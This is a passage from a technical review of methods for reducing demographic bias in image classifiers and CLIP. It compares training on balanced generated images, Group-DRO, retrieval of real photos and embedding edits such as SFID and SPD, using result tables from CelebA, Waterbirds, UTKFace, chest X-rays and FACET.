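The evidence for training on generated pictures is stronger than the evidence for D3G. Several teams have trained networks with and without generated pictures and measured accuracy for each group on real images, which Hickmon did not do. But most of these experiments tested whether generated pictures can replace missing photos in a narrow task, such as recognising blond hair, where real labelled photos are available but scarce for some groups. D3G, by contrast, is meant for people who have no labelled photos and want a general-purpose model to recognise any class they name.

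### Why adding generated images to real ones can fail

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) explains why the obvious approach, adding generated pictures of the scarce groups to the real photos, can create a new shortcut. Suppose a set of real photos has 90 smiling men, 10 smiling women, 10 unsmiling men and 90 unsmiling women. Adding 80 generated smiling women and 80 generated unsmiling men gives 90 people in each group, but every generated woman smiles, while 90% of the real women don't. Generated pictures carry faint traces of the software that made them, and a network that detects these traces can classify 340 of the 360 pictures correctly from gender and source alone. On new real photos, it would make the same errors as a network trained without the generated pictures.

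Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding pictures can't remove this problem. If G records whether an image is real or generated, then for every possible addition to a skewed dataset

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

The reason is simple. However many pictures someone adds, the real photos among them are as skewed as they were.

Their solution, called FFR, keeps the two kinds of image apart. A network first trains on generated pictures with equal numbers from each group, made with Stable Diffusion and prompts that name the group and the class. It then trains on the real photos. Qraitem and colleagues tested the order of the stages on SpuCo Animals, a set of dog and bird photos in which the background usually gives away the class:

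| Training images | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Generated only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real, then generated | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Generated, then real (FFR) | 72.6% | 83.4% |

They also separated the benefit of balance from the benefit of using any generated pictures, which Hickmon's test of D3G could not do. The task was to recognise smiles in celebrity portraits where smiling was correlated with one gender. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated pictures, 69.6% after pretraining on generated pictures as skewed as the real ones, and 82.3% after pretraining on balanced ones. Balance accounts for a little over half of the gain. This is the clearest evidence in the field that the demographic mix of generated pictures matters, although it concerns smiles, not professions.

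### Plain and fine-tuned generators

Pictures from a general-purpose generator often look unlike the photos a classifier will have to sort. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, tested whether fine-tuning the generator on the real training photos helps. They compared four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4:

- Plain Stable Diffusion gets only a prompt that names the class and the group, such as "photo of a male person with blond hair".
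- LoRA fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights on real photos from one group.
- DreamBooth learns a made-up word that stands for the look of 100 real photos from one group.
- Clustered DreamBooth sorts each group's photos into as many as 20 clusters of similar ones and fine-tunes a separate generator on each cluster.

Each version produced 5,000 pictures per group, and CLIP then ranked them with the score

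α × (similarity to the class name) + (1 − α) × (similarity to the average real photo of the group)

with α usually set to 0.5. Basu and colleagues kept the top 75% of each group. Since the filter compares a picture only with others of its own group, it can't remove more blond men than blond women, as a single threshold for everyone could. With clustered DreamBooth, choosing pictures at random instead lowered worst-group accuracy by about three points on each dataset.

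Basu and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, on the selected pictures. Finally, they froze every layer except the last and fitted that layer to the real photos. The last layer can reweight existing features but can't create new ones, so training it on the skewed photos is less likely to restore the old shortcut. FFR instead retrains the whole network at this step.

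The three tasks were recognising blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are scarce; telling water birds from land birds in Waterbirds, where few water birds appear on land; and telling male from female faces in UTKFace, where the training set mostly shows women and boys. The table gives worst-group accuracy on each dataset, followed by the result on a version in which Basu and colleagues made 99.9% of the training images fit the stereotype.

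| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8% → 31.7% | 63.7% → 29.0% | 74.3% → 31.0% |
| FFR | 68.9% → 22.8% | 69.5% → 57.3% | 67.4% → 55.0% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 76.4% → 77.1% | 74.6% → 69.9% | 62.0% → 67.8% |
| LoRA | 82.3% → 73.5% | 86.5% → 61.5% | 68.6% → 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 82.1% → 78.8% | 89.3% → 82.4% | 57.9% → 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.1% → 81.8% | 88.1% → 84.2% | 76.0% → 60.5% |
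| Group-DRO, no generated images | 88.9% → 27.2% | 91.4% → 23.5% | 81.6% → 30.5% |

On CelebA, plain Stable Diffusion raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 76.4%, and the best fine-tuned generator raised it to 84.1%. But Group-DRO, an older method by Sagawa and colleagues, reached 88.9% without a single generated picture. It changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all photos, so a network can do well while failing a small group. Group-DRO looks for the weights θ that minimise the error L of whichever group g is doing worst:

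min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

To do this, it needs a group label for every training photo. So do the fine-tuned generators, which learn from one group at a time.

Synthetic training improved accuracy for the worst group but lowered average accuracy. On CelebA, the average fell from 94.9% with ordinary training to 88.4% with clustered DreamBooth and 84.2% with plain Stable Diffusion, compared with 92.9% for Group-DRO. These averages must give larger groups more weight, because four equally weighted groups with one at 47.8% could not average more than 87%. The drop therefore mostly reflects noticeably lower accuracy on the common groups.

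The ranking reverses when the real photos are extremely skewed. With 99.9% of CelebA's training images fitting the stereotype, Group-DRO fell to 27.2%, below ordinary training, while clustered DreamBooth stayed at 81.8%. Group-DRO can give rare photos more weight, but it can't add new photos of blond men, and the network probably memorises the few it has. Starting Group-DRO from a network already trained on the clustered DreamBooth pictures raised its result from 27.2% to 64.4% on CelebA and from 23.5% to 81.8% on Waterbirds.

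Fine-tuning a generator on pictures of blond men is also hard when there are hardly any. Basu and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on blond women and then asked for men, with extra emphasis on "male" in the prompt. The generator could learn the look of CelebA portraits from the pictures of women and apply it to men.

Their experiments also confirm the warning against mixing. When they combined the real CelebA photos with balanced clustered DreamBooth pictures in one training stage, worst-group accuracy was 48.3%, almost the same as with no generated pictures. It was 84.1% when they used the same generated pictures in a separate stage.

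### Faces that make the classifier worse

UTKFace's training set had 5,730 women, 636 girls, 934 boys and only 103 men, so a network could learn to treat signs of adulthood as signs of being female. This dataset is the counterexample because synthetic images lowered worst-group accuracy, from 74.3% to 62.0% with plain Stable Diffusion and to 57.9% with DreamBooth. Both drops are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. The girls in DreamBooth's images covered a narrow range of ages and appearances, which may explain its result.

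Clustered DreamBooth generated more varied pictures of girls and reached 76.0%, slightly above ordinary training. But the gain depended on a separate change, a term Basu and colleagues added to the training objective to pull images of the same class together in the embedding space. Without that term, clustered DreamBooth scored 72.7%, below ordinary training.

In the 99.9% version, clustered DreamBooth did worse than plain Stable Diffusion, with 60.5% accuracy against 67.8%. The generator had to draw girls after fine-tuning on boys. Some images were greyscale, some showed boys, and some looked nothing like UTKFace photos. The CLIP filter did not remove these images because there were too few real photos of girls to compare them with. All the generated sets still did far better than ordinary training, which scored 31.0%. Plain Stable Diffusion lowered accuracy by 12 points when the real photos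 were moderately skewed and raised it by 37 when they were extremely skewed.

### Retraining CLIP on counterfactual images

None of these classifiers is a zero-shot model. *They're All Doctors* comes closer to D3G's purpose by retraining CLIP itself on pictures of about 270 professions. Its dataset, like *SocialCounterfactuals*, consists of counterfactual images. A language model wrote neutral captions such as "A chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup", and SDXL Turbo drew three pictures for each. Other software found the visible parts of the body, such as the face, hair, arms and legs, and SDXL redrew only those parts, varying the person's nationality, age, gender, skin colour, build and hair. Clothes, tools and background stayed the same. This produced about 100,000 pictures of professions, and a similar set on other subjects added about 100,000 more.

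The training objective has two parts:

L = β₁ L_CLIP + β₀ L_cf

L_CLIP is CLIP's usual contrastive objective. L_cf pulls the different versions of one scene together in the embedding space and pushes them away from other scenes. If a man and a woman in the same coat, holding the same stethoscope, get nearly the same embedding, gender has little effect on how close either one is to "nurse". Adding L_cf made little difference. On one set of photos, MaxSkew for race was 0.41 without it and 0.39 with it, so most of the benefit seems to come from the synthetic images.

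Fine-tuning can make a model forget other things it has learned. To limit this, *They're All Doctors* averages the weights of the old and new models:

θ = (1 − α) θ_CLIP + α θ_new

Setting α = 0 gives the original CLIP, and α = 1 gives the fully retrained model. D3G's text weight also balances old and new, but it mixes class vectors, while α mixes the networks that produce every embedding.

With α = 0.5, MaxSkew in image search changed as follows for two sizes of CLIP. FairFace contains cropped faces, and PATA contains photos of people in 20 kinds of scene.

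| Model and photos | Race | Gender | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, FairFace | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16, FairFace | 0.41 → 0.25 | 0.26 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.41 |
| ViT-B/32, PATA | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.70 |
| ViT-B/16, PATA | 0.46 → 0.39 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.78 → 0.63 |

*They're All Doctors* reports a 40 to 66% improvement in search fairness. That range fits only the ViT-B/16 model on FairFace, where MaxSkew and a related ranking measure fell by 38 to 67%. On PATA, MaxSkew fell by 0 to 28%. FairFace images are cropped faces, which contain almost no evidence of a profession. A fairer result on them shows that CLIP associates faces with job titles less strongly, but not that it has become better at recognising evidence of a profession, such as a doctor's coat.

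For the 20 most gender-biased professions, photos of women and photos of men had differed in their similarity to the profession's name by an average of 0.0145, and this fell to 0.0065. CLIP uses a constant, T, to turn similarities into probabilities. With T at 0.01, a difference of 0.0145 multiplies the profession's odds over a gender-neutral rival class by about 4.3, and a difference of 0.0065 multiplies them by about 1.9. Gender therefore had substantially less effect, though the photos didn't necessarily show people doing those jobs.

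The other result is that recall on PATA's scenes rose by 2 to 6 percentage points for each of ten combinations of race and gender. The lowest scores, 82% for Indian women and Black men, rose to 87% and 86% respectively. The gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 8 points to 6. D3G is meant to produce this outcome, but the task here was matching photos to descriptions of scenes, not recognising professions.

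Retraining made the models fairer but reduced their general accuracy, a loss that D3G avoids. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63% to 55% for ViT-B/32 and from 68% to 61% for ViT-B/16, while performance at finding photos from captions hardly changed. Keeping α at or below about 0.2 avoided the loss on ImageNet but also removed much of the gain in fairness.

SynthFairCLIP, a larger research initiative along these lines, has time on the European supercomputer MareNostrum 5. It trains CLIP models on web data and generated pictures, with demographic attributes balanced across professions and activities. It lists models, training data and evaluation tools among its releases. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a paper or any fairness results, so its models aren't yet evidence for or against the approach.

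### Chest X-rays

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in medical imaging, where errors can delay treatment. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 68,000 real chest X-rays, with prompts that gave the patient's age, race and sex followed by the radiologist's summary. The resulting generator, RoentGen-v2, made 565,154 X-rays with equal numbers of men and women and roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White patients. There were fewer Asian patients because the generator failed more often on them.

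Other software checked whether each X-ray matched the age, race and sex in its prompt. If it didn't, the generator tried up to three more times. It produced no acceptable image for 9.4% of the prompts, nearly always because of race and never because of sex. The real training data had 45,102 X-rays from White patients and only 2,452 from Asian patients, so the generator had the most trouble with Asian patients, the group that most needed extra images.

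Moroianu and colleagues trained disease classifiers on real X-rays, on generated ones, on a mixture, and in two stages, first on generated X-rays and then on real ones. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with a disease higher than a random patient without it. On X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), AUROC was 0.661 with real images alone, 0.696 with the mixture and 0.726 with two-stage training. Two-stage training had the highest AUROC on all five test sets, though it barely beat the mixture on one, CheXpert.

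To assess fairness, they measured the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups of patients in AUROC and in underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the classifier labels as having no finding. The table shows each gap for training on real images only and then for two-stage training. They trained the classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, and the other datasets come from other hospitals.

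| Groups and test set | Gap in AUROC | Gap in underdiagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and race, MIMIC-CXR | 0.149 → 0.149 | 0.260 → 0.210 |
| Sex and race, CheXpert | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.123 → 0.099 |
| Sex and age, MIMIC-CXR | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.614 → 0.519 |
| Sex and age, CheXpert | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.434 → 0.346 |
| Sex and age, NIH | 0.210 → 0.168 | 0.349 → 0.269 |
| Sex and age, PadChest | 0.295 → 0.315 | 0.603 → 0.490 |

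The underdiagnosis gap narrowed in every comparison, by 19.3% on average, but it is still large. On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rates of the best and worst combinations of sex and age differ by 52 percentage points. The AUROC gap between groups defined by sex and race didn't change on MIMIC-CXR, and the gap between groups defined by sex and age widened on PadChest. AUROC rose in all eight PadChest groups, however, and the gap widened only because the best-served group gained more than the worst-served one.

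The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from demographic balance. The generated set was more than eight times the size of the real one, and none of the four training strategies used an equally large set with the original mix of patients. More images of any kind might also have helped the groups with weaker results.

A generator trained on skewed data may also produce poor images of patients from rare groups. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "imbalanced generator problem". In the paper's training data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 X-rays each. The paper's generator, CompDiff, encodes age, sex and race separately from the medical text and then combines them. It can therefore generate an X-ray of an Asian woman over 80 from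 what it has learned about Asian patients, women and people over 80, even if no training image combined all three.

To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and had the generators produce images of them. For all 16, CompDiff's images were closer on average to the real ones than those of RoentGen-v2 and a third generator, FairDiffusion. Two radiologists, who didn't know where each image came from, rated the realism of CompDiff's images at 4.17 out of 5, FairDiffusion's at 4.13, RoentGen-v2's at 2.36 and real X-rays at 4.92.

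Classifiers trained only on generated X-rays also missed disease less often with CompDiff's images (40% of cases) than with FairDiffusion's (44%) or RoentGen-v2's (46%). Ibrahim and colleagues then tested classifiers whose training ended with real X-rays. The group that did worst with RoentGen-v2 did better with CompDiff in 84% of comparisons by sex, 88% by race and 72% by age. These figures compare generators, so they don't show whether CompDiff narrows the gaps left by training on real X-rays alone.

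In a side experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that naming the patient's age, sex and race in the text prompt made the generated X-rays less realistic than leaving them out, with an FID of 94.5 against 70.9 (lower is better). Moving the same details into CompDiff's separate encoder gave an FID of 71.6. They suggest that demographic and medical details compete for space in CLIP's representation of the prompt. D3G puts the group and the profession into one short prompt, so similar competition could make the profession harder to recognize in its pictures, though nobody has measured this for professions.

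### Conditions for success

The best results came from generators that had learned from images like those in the test. When Basu and colleagues asked plain Stable Diffusion for a water bird on land, more than half of the pictures contained water, even with an instruction to leave it out. Fine-tuning the generator with DreamBooth raised the classifier's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.6% to 89.3%. On CelebA, the FID between generated and real photos of blond men (lower means more similar) was 92 for plain Stable Diffusion and 47 for clustered DreamBooth. Both X-ray generators had also trained on real X-rays.

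This is still needed with a newer general-purpose generator. *SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) used FLUX.2 to generate 1,000 faces from a generic prompt and 1,000 from prompts that cycled through ages, races and genders. The demographic prompts made the groups much more even, but the faces became more alike, with the average distance between each face and its nearest neighbour falling from 0.257 to 0.201. That distance was 0.751 for the paper's own generator, which was trained on about 50,000 real face embeddings. Balanced prompts can therefore supply the right number of people from each group while giving a network little variety to learn from.

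A final step on real images is common to most of the successes, but its effect varies. Basu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy before and after it:

| Generator | CelebA | Waterbirds | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFR | 48.9% → 68.9% | 45.3% → 69.5% | 66.1% → 67.4% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 78.3% → 76.4% | 65.4% → 74.6% | 68.0% → 62.0% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 83.9% → 84.1% | 87.4% → 88.1% | 66.9% → 76.0% |

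When the generated pictures already resembled the real ones, as on CelebA and Waterbirds with clustered DreamBooth, the real photos added less than a point. On UTKFace, the real photos helped clustered DreamBooth but hurt plain Stable Diffusion. Basu and colleagues attribute their advantage over FFR to retraining only the last layer. The table casts doubt on this, because on CelebA their network was already 29 points ahead before it was trained on any of the real photos. Their filter or training objective may explain more of the advantage.

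In the X-ray experiments, real images improved accuracy but seem to have brought back part of the bias. For groups defined by sex and age, the classifiers trained only on generated X-rays had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps, smaller than those of the two-stage classifiers.

Real images don't have to come last, either. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Fair*, start with a network that has trained on skewed real photos and correct it with balanced generated ones. In the tests by Qraitem and colleagues, this order did worse, probably because the network adapted too closely to the generated pictures. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by updating only some of the weights. For each group of weights, they calculate the gradient g, the direction in which training would push it, on real photos, on generated pictures with the same skew, and on balanced generated pictures. Two differences then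 guide the choice:

Δ₁ = |g(real) − g(skewed generated)|

Δ₂ = |g(skewed generated) − g(balanced generated)|

A large Δ₁ means that the weights are sensitive to whether a picture is real, and a large Δ₂ means that they are sensitive to demographic balance. Zhao and colleagues update only weights with a small Δ₁ and a large Δ₂. They report that this improves fairness on CelebA and UTKFace while maintaining overall accuracy. The method doesn't require group labels for the real photos.

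The case for generated pictures is strongest when there are almost no real examples of a group. With moderate imbalance, Group-DRO had better worst-group accuracy than every synthetic method on all three of Basu and colleagues' datasets. CLIP's training data are probably closer to the moderate case for gender, since men only modestly outnumber women in LAION-400M. Some combinations of race, age and occupation may be nearly absent, though. Someone with real photos of every group in a profession would therefore do well to try Group-DRO before generating anything. D3G's intended users don't have those photos, so they also can't fine-tune the generator on them or finish by training on real images.

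## Ways to reduce the disparity without generating images

Generating pictures is worthwhile only if easier methods don't work as well. One is to reword the prompts. In Hickmon's test, adding "male" and "female" to the prompts increased the number of correct answers more than any set of pictures did. Another is to use real photos, which someone has to find but not make. A third is to edit CLIP's embeddings, which requires no pictures of the professions.

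### Retrieving real photos

An image generator learns from its training data, so its pictures of female doctors can't contain more information about them than those data do. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. Let T be what a classifier needs to learn, D the training data, and S a set of generated pictures that depends on T only through D. Then

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; D)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Anyone with access to D could therefore skip the generator and retrieve the relevant photos.

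In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), Geng, Hsieh and colleagues compared generated pictures with real photos by fine-tuning a CLIP model on each. The generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the real photos came from LAION-2B, the data Stable Diffusion was trained on. To find the photos, they searched either for captions that contained a class name or for images and captions whose CLIP embeddings were close to a prompt for the class. They then scored both sets with CLIP and kept the 30% of pictures that best matched each class.

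The five tasks were to recognise everyday objects, textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. Real photos matched or beat an equal number of generated pictures on all five. The difference was largest for aircraft, where a linear probe fitted to the original model's embeddings was right 64.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated pictures raised this to 68.7%, and fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved photos raised it to 82.7%. Adding generated pictures to the retrieved photos lowered accuracy.

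The model needed about 500,000 generated aircraft pictures to match the probe accuracy it reached with 15,000 real ones. Even then, the model fine-tuned on real photos had much better zero-shot accuracy, 39.5% against 28.9%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures look enough like aircraft to improve the embeddings in general, but often have the wrong engines or wheels, so the model can't learn from them to tell aircraft types apart. To test this, they had Stable Diffusion partly redraw the retrieved photos. Any redrawing lowered accuracy on aircraft, but training on moderately redrawn photos, which kept the correct engines, still gave better accuracy than training on pictures generated from scratch. Generated pictures of professions could lower accuracy in a similar way if they show the wrong uniforms or tools.

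None of the five tasks involves people, and Geng and colleagues leave fairness to future work. They also fine-tuned CLIP on thousands of pictures, whereas D3G averages a few and leaves CLIP unchanged. Udandarao and colleagues used a method closer to D3G, and with it retrieved photos beat generated pictures by only 0.14 points on average. The advantage was 1.3 points with TCL and 1.4 with BLIP, two other image-text models. Their retrieved photos were also more varied. On a scale where 0 means that all the pictures of a class have identical embeddings, the retrieved ImageNet photos scored about 0.3 and the generated pictures about 0.2.

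### Combinations that are rare in the data

Geng and colleagues give one argument for generators, that they can combine things that seldom or never appear together in their training data. A generator that has learned from many doctors and many older Black women may be able to draw an older Black female doctor even if it has hardly seen one. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits how much information the pictures contain, not how easily a classifier can use it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a second source of information, since its text encoder is a CLIP model that OpenAI trained on other data.

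*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) supports the reply. Its method makes image-text models rely less on misleading features by adding decoy classes made of pictures of those features. Generated pictures improved accuracy more than retrieved ones, according to the paper, because the generator could produce the exact scene required.

For D3G, though, retrieval would run out of photos only if a combination were extremely rare. If only one in 100 million of LAION-2B's image-text pairs showed an older Black female doctor, there would still be about 20 such photos, and D3G uses at most five pictures per prompt. The harder problem is finding them, because captions may not mention a doctor's gender or race, and a CLIP search for "a photo of a female doctor" returns the women that CLIP already recognises best. It would be safer to find doctors by their captions and then sort them with the FairFace classifier.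 That should work for gender, but not for groups such as Latino people, whom FairFace usually misclassifies.

Newer generators don't necessarily close the gap between generated pictures and real photos. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, generated training pictures for 200 ImageNet classes with models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts were class names, classifiers trained on pictures from newer models tended to do worse on real photos, although the newer models followed prompts better. In CLIP's embedding space, pictures from many of the newer models formed tight clusters that missed much of the variety in real photos, while SDXL's pictures lay away from the real photos altogether.

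D3G also uses SDXL with short prompts, so it may have the same problem. Detailed captions helped in these tests, but a language model wrote them by describing real photos, which D3G's users may not have. Some of the damage doesn't come from the prompts. SDXL works on compressed images, and just compressing and re-expanding real photos lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on them from 73.0% to 69.7%. If that damage is the same for every class, it matters less to D3G than a failure to draw certain kinds of doctor.

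Two other recent papers give reasons for caution about generated training data. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) found that traditional augmentation, which alters existing training images, achieved most of the largest gains that generated pictures produced when the number of training steps was the same. Its generators were trained only on the classifier's own training data, so they could not add outside information. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained a network on generated pictures with correct labels and real photos with wrong ones. The network did badly on real photos, but a test on generated pictures alone would not have revealed this. D3G's users would risk missing poor performance on real photos in the same way if they chose the text weight by testing on generated pictures.

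### Removing gender from the embeddings

Editing the embeddings takes less work than either kind of picture. SPD, the method from *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, finds the directions in CLIP's embedding space that reveal a person's gender and removes them. It learns these directions from the FairFace photos, so the user needs no photos of doctors or nurses. The steps are:

1. Train a linear classifier, f(x) = Wx + b, to predict gender from the embedding x. The rows of W are directions along which men and women differ.
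2. Convert those rows into perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix Uₜ, and remove them from every embedding:

   x ← x − UₜᵀUₜx

3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, because several directions carry information about gender. Together, the directions found form the matrix U.
4. Remove all of them from the embedding of each new photo:

   x′ = x − UᵀUx

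5. Add back a neutral value in the same directions:

   x″ = x′ + UᵀUx̄

Here x̄ is the average embedding of the faces whose gender was hardest for a separate classifier to predict. Suppose gender lies along a single direction, where a woman's photo has the value 0.5, a man's has −0.3 and x̄ has 0.1. The method changes both photos' values to 0.1 and leaves the parts of their embeddings at right angles to that direction the same.

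The same algebra applies to class vectors. For a class vector t,

(x − UᵀUx) · t = x · (t − UᵀUt)

Removing the gender directions from the class vectors gives the same scores as removing them from the photos, as long as nobody rescales the class vectors afterwards. D3G also changes only the class vectors, but it leaves most of the text's bias toward "nurse". This projection removes all of the bias along the directions it finds, without using any pictures, but it also removes any evidence about the job that lies in those directions.

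SFID, the earlier method by Jung and colleagues, edits individual numbers in the embedding. It replaces each of the 50 numbers most useful for predicting gender with its average over faces of uncertain gender. The SPD paper tested how well such edits hide an attribute by training new classifiers on edited FairFace embeddings, with SFID replacing 100 of the 512 numbers. The table shows how often these classifiers still predicted the attribute that each edit was meant to remove.

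| Edit | Gender predicted | Race predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% |
| SFID, 100 numbers replaced | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| SPD, 1 direction removed | 92.9% | 71.5% |
| SPD, 5 directions removed | 67.7% | 27.5% |
| SPD, 10 directions removed | 59.3% | 19.1% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 14.3% |

SFID hides almost no demographic information from a classifier that uses the whole embedding. SPD hides much more, but removing many directions can damage other information. Removing ten race directions lowered accuracy on gender from 94.7% to 68.3%, and removing ten age directions lowered accuracy on race from 71.4% to 30.8%. Gender was easier to isolate, since removing ten gender directions hardly affected accuracy on race or age.

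### Results on FACET

Both papers tested their methods on FACET's 52 occupations and other classes of people. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/32. ΔDP is almost certainly the average gap in recall between men and women. The ± values are standard deviations over 1,000 random resamplings of the test photos.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ΔDP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 52.17 ± 0.58 | 11.60 ± 0.93 |
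| Prompt-Debias | 51.96 ± 0.53 | 10.56 ± 0.87 |
| SFID | 52.14 ± 0.53 | 10.15 ± 0.85 |
| SPD | 51.29 ± 0.52 | 9.94 ± 0.76 |

SPD narrowed the gap by 14% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Its gap was 0.21 points smaller than SFID's, a difference of about a quarter of either method's standard deviation, so the test doesn't show which is better. Even its 1.66-point improvement over unmodified CLIP is less than two standard deviations. Resampling the difference between methods would have made the comparison more precise, since every method classifies the same photos. SPD also had the smallest gap with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder (9.55 against 11.08 without editing) and with another model, XVLM (9.85 against 11.72), though accuracy fell slightly in both cases.

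SPD makes gender hard to predict, yet oddly leaves 86% of the gap. One possible reason is that FairFace shows faces, while FACET's photos may also reveal gender through bodies and clothes. The SPD paper found that only 40 of the 100 numbers most useful for predicting gender were the same in both datasets. Men and women in the same occupation may also wear different clothes or work in different places, which would affect recognition even if CLIP ignored gender. An average of absolute gaps also can't reach zero in practice, because chance differences count as gaps.

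Prompt-Debias is the fairest comparison for D3G because it also leaves the photo embeddings unchanged. Jung and colleagues describe it as projecting biased directions out of the text embeddings, though the SPD paper attributes the same figures to a method with learned prompts. It narrowed the gap by about one point on ViT-B/32 and by 0.7 and 1.4 points on the other two models, where it also slightly raised accuracy. D3G would need to do better than this to justify generating images.

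The evidence for race is indirect and weaker. Jung and colleagues used FairFace's race labels to edit the embeddings and compared three skin-tone groups in FACET. For ViT-B/32, the average gap between the best and worst groups fell only from 13.54 to 13.31 points. The gap in the worst single class fell from 44.62 to 32.71 points, but with the other two models it fell by only 1.3 and 2.3 points. They give no error ranges for these results.

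Cost is no obstacle. Preparing SFID took about a minute for each encoder, and using it added 0.008 milliseconds per photo.

### Correcting CLIP from the inside

Yeo and colleagues edit the image encoder's attention heads instead of its final output. They look at images in which a person's gender goes against the stereotype of the job, and measure how much each head favours the correct occupation over its closest rival. Heads that matter more when CLIP is wrong probably carry the stereotype, and heads that matter more when CLIP is right probably carry evidence about the job. The method replaces the output of the first kind with its average over all images, as Yasser and colleagues also did. It strengthens the output z of the second kind with

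z ← z + u (z · u) / (u · u)

where u is the difference between the text embeddings of two features that distinguish the classes, which a language model supplies. The formula doubles the part of z that points along u.

Yeo and colleagues chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested the result on generated pictures of 152 others. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the average gap between men and women fell from 16.3 to 9.4 points, and the gap in the ten worst occupations fell from 74.0 to 10.0. With two larger models, another method that edits only the text embeddings had a slightly smaller average gap (9.2 against 9.8 points, and 9.4 against 10.1). Yeo and colleagues' method didn't need human group labels, because CLIP's gender predictions were 99% accurate on these pictures and gave the same results.

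These numbers probably overstate how much the method helps. The main results give the gaps but not the separate accuracies for men and women, so some of the narrowing could come from lower accuracy for one gender. Yeo and colleagues also chose the ten occupations with the largest original gaps, which were probably large partly by chance. With about 17 test pictures per gender in each occupation, chance could also account for much of the remaining gaps.

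Peng and colleagues correct CLIP's reliance on context. They estimate which parts of a photo belong to the background, calculate the score that the background alone would give each class, and subtract a share of it:

corrected score = S(photo, class) − λ S

They then combine the object's embedding with those of other scenes and average the results, which imitates seeing the same object in many places. They tested this on a gender-balanced set of photos, where CLIP had to tell whether a person was a man or a woman and nearby objects could mislead it. Accuracy rose from 85.6% to 91.8% for women and fell from 91.8% to 91.0% for men, shrinking the gap from 6.2 points to 0.8. The method adds very little computation because it generates embeddings instead of pictures. Recognising professions is a different problem, because the method relies on separating an object from its surroundings, and a doctor's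 gender is part of the person being classified.

### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Data needed | Group labels | Training | Evidence on group disparities | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender words in prompts | Class names | None | None | None, only overall accuracy | Nobody knows why it helps |
| D3G | Class names, an image generator, and labelled photos to set the text weight | None | None | None, only overall accuracy | Stereotyped or uniform pictures |
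| Retrieved photos | A searchable photo collection | Needed to balance groups | None if averaged | None for people | Search can miss the people CLIP misses |
| Several vectors per class | Class names and descriptions | None | None | Small gains by income, mixed results by gender | One misleading vector can decide the result |
| SFID and SPD | Photos of faces | Yes, for the faces | Small classifiers only | Gender gap on FACET down 12% to 16% | Most of the gap remains |
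| Attention-head edits | Some labelled images of the task | Yes, or CLIP's guesses | None | FACET: women doctors recognised 30% of the time, up from 13% | Moves some errors to other classes |
| Context correction | Other scenes or descriptions of them | None | None | Gap of 6.2 points cut to 0.8 when predicting gender, none for professions | Can't separate gender from role |
| Training on balanced generated pictures | A generator and usually real photos of the task | Usually | Yes | Large gains on hair colour, mixed on faces and X-rays | Lower accuracy for common groups |
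| Retraining CLIP on counterfactual images | About 200,000 generated pictures | None | Yes | Fairer search, and a gap of 8 points cut to 6 for scenes | Lower general accuracy |
| Group-DRO | Labelled real photos of the task | Yes, for every photo | Yes | Worst-group accuracy on hair colour up from 48% to 89% | Fails when a group is almost absent |

SFID and SPD are currently the best-supported methods for someone who has only class names. The labelled faces they need already exist, and researchers have tested both methods on real photos of people at work. The improvement is small, though, and someone with labelled photos for the task can do much better with Group-DRO.

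### A fair test on FACET

The approaches that don't retrain CLIP could compete directly on FACET. The test should use one CLIP model throughout, preferably one trained on LAION-2B, so that retrieval searches the same data that the classifier learned from. As Geng and colleagues did, it should discard any retrieved photo that duplicates a test photo. Half of the FACET photos would serve to choose settings such as the text weight, and the other half would supply the results. Every condition would start from the same text:

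| Condition | Change to the classifier |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | 20 generated pictures per class, with no gender in the prompts |
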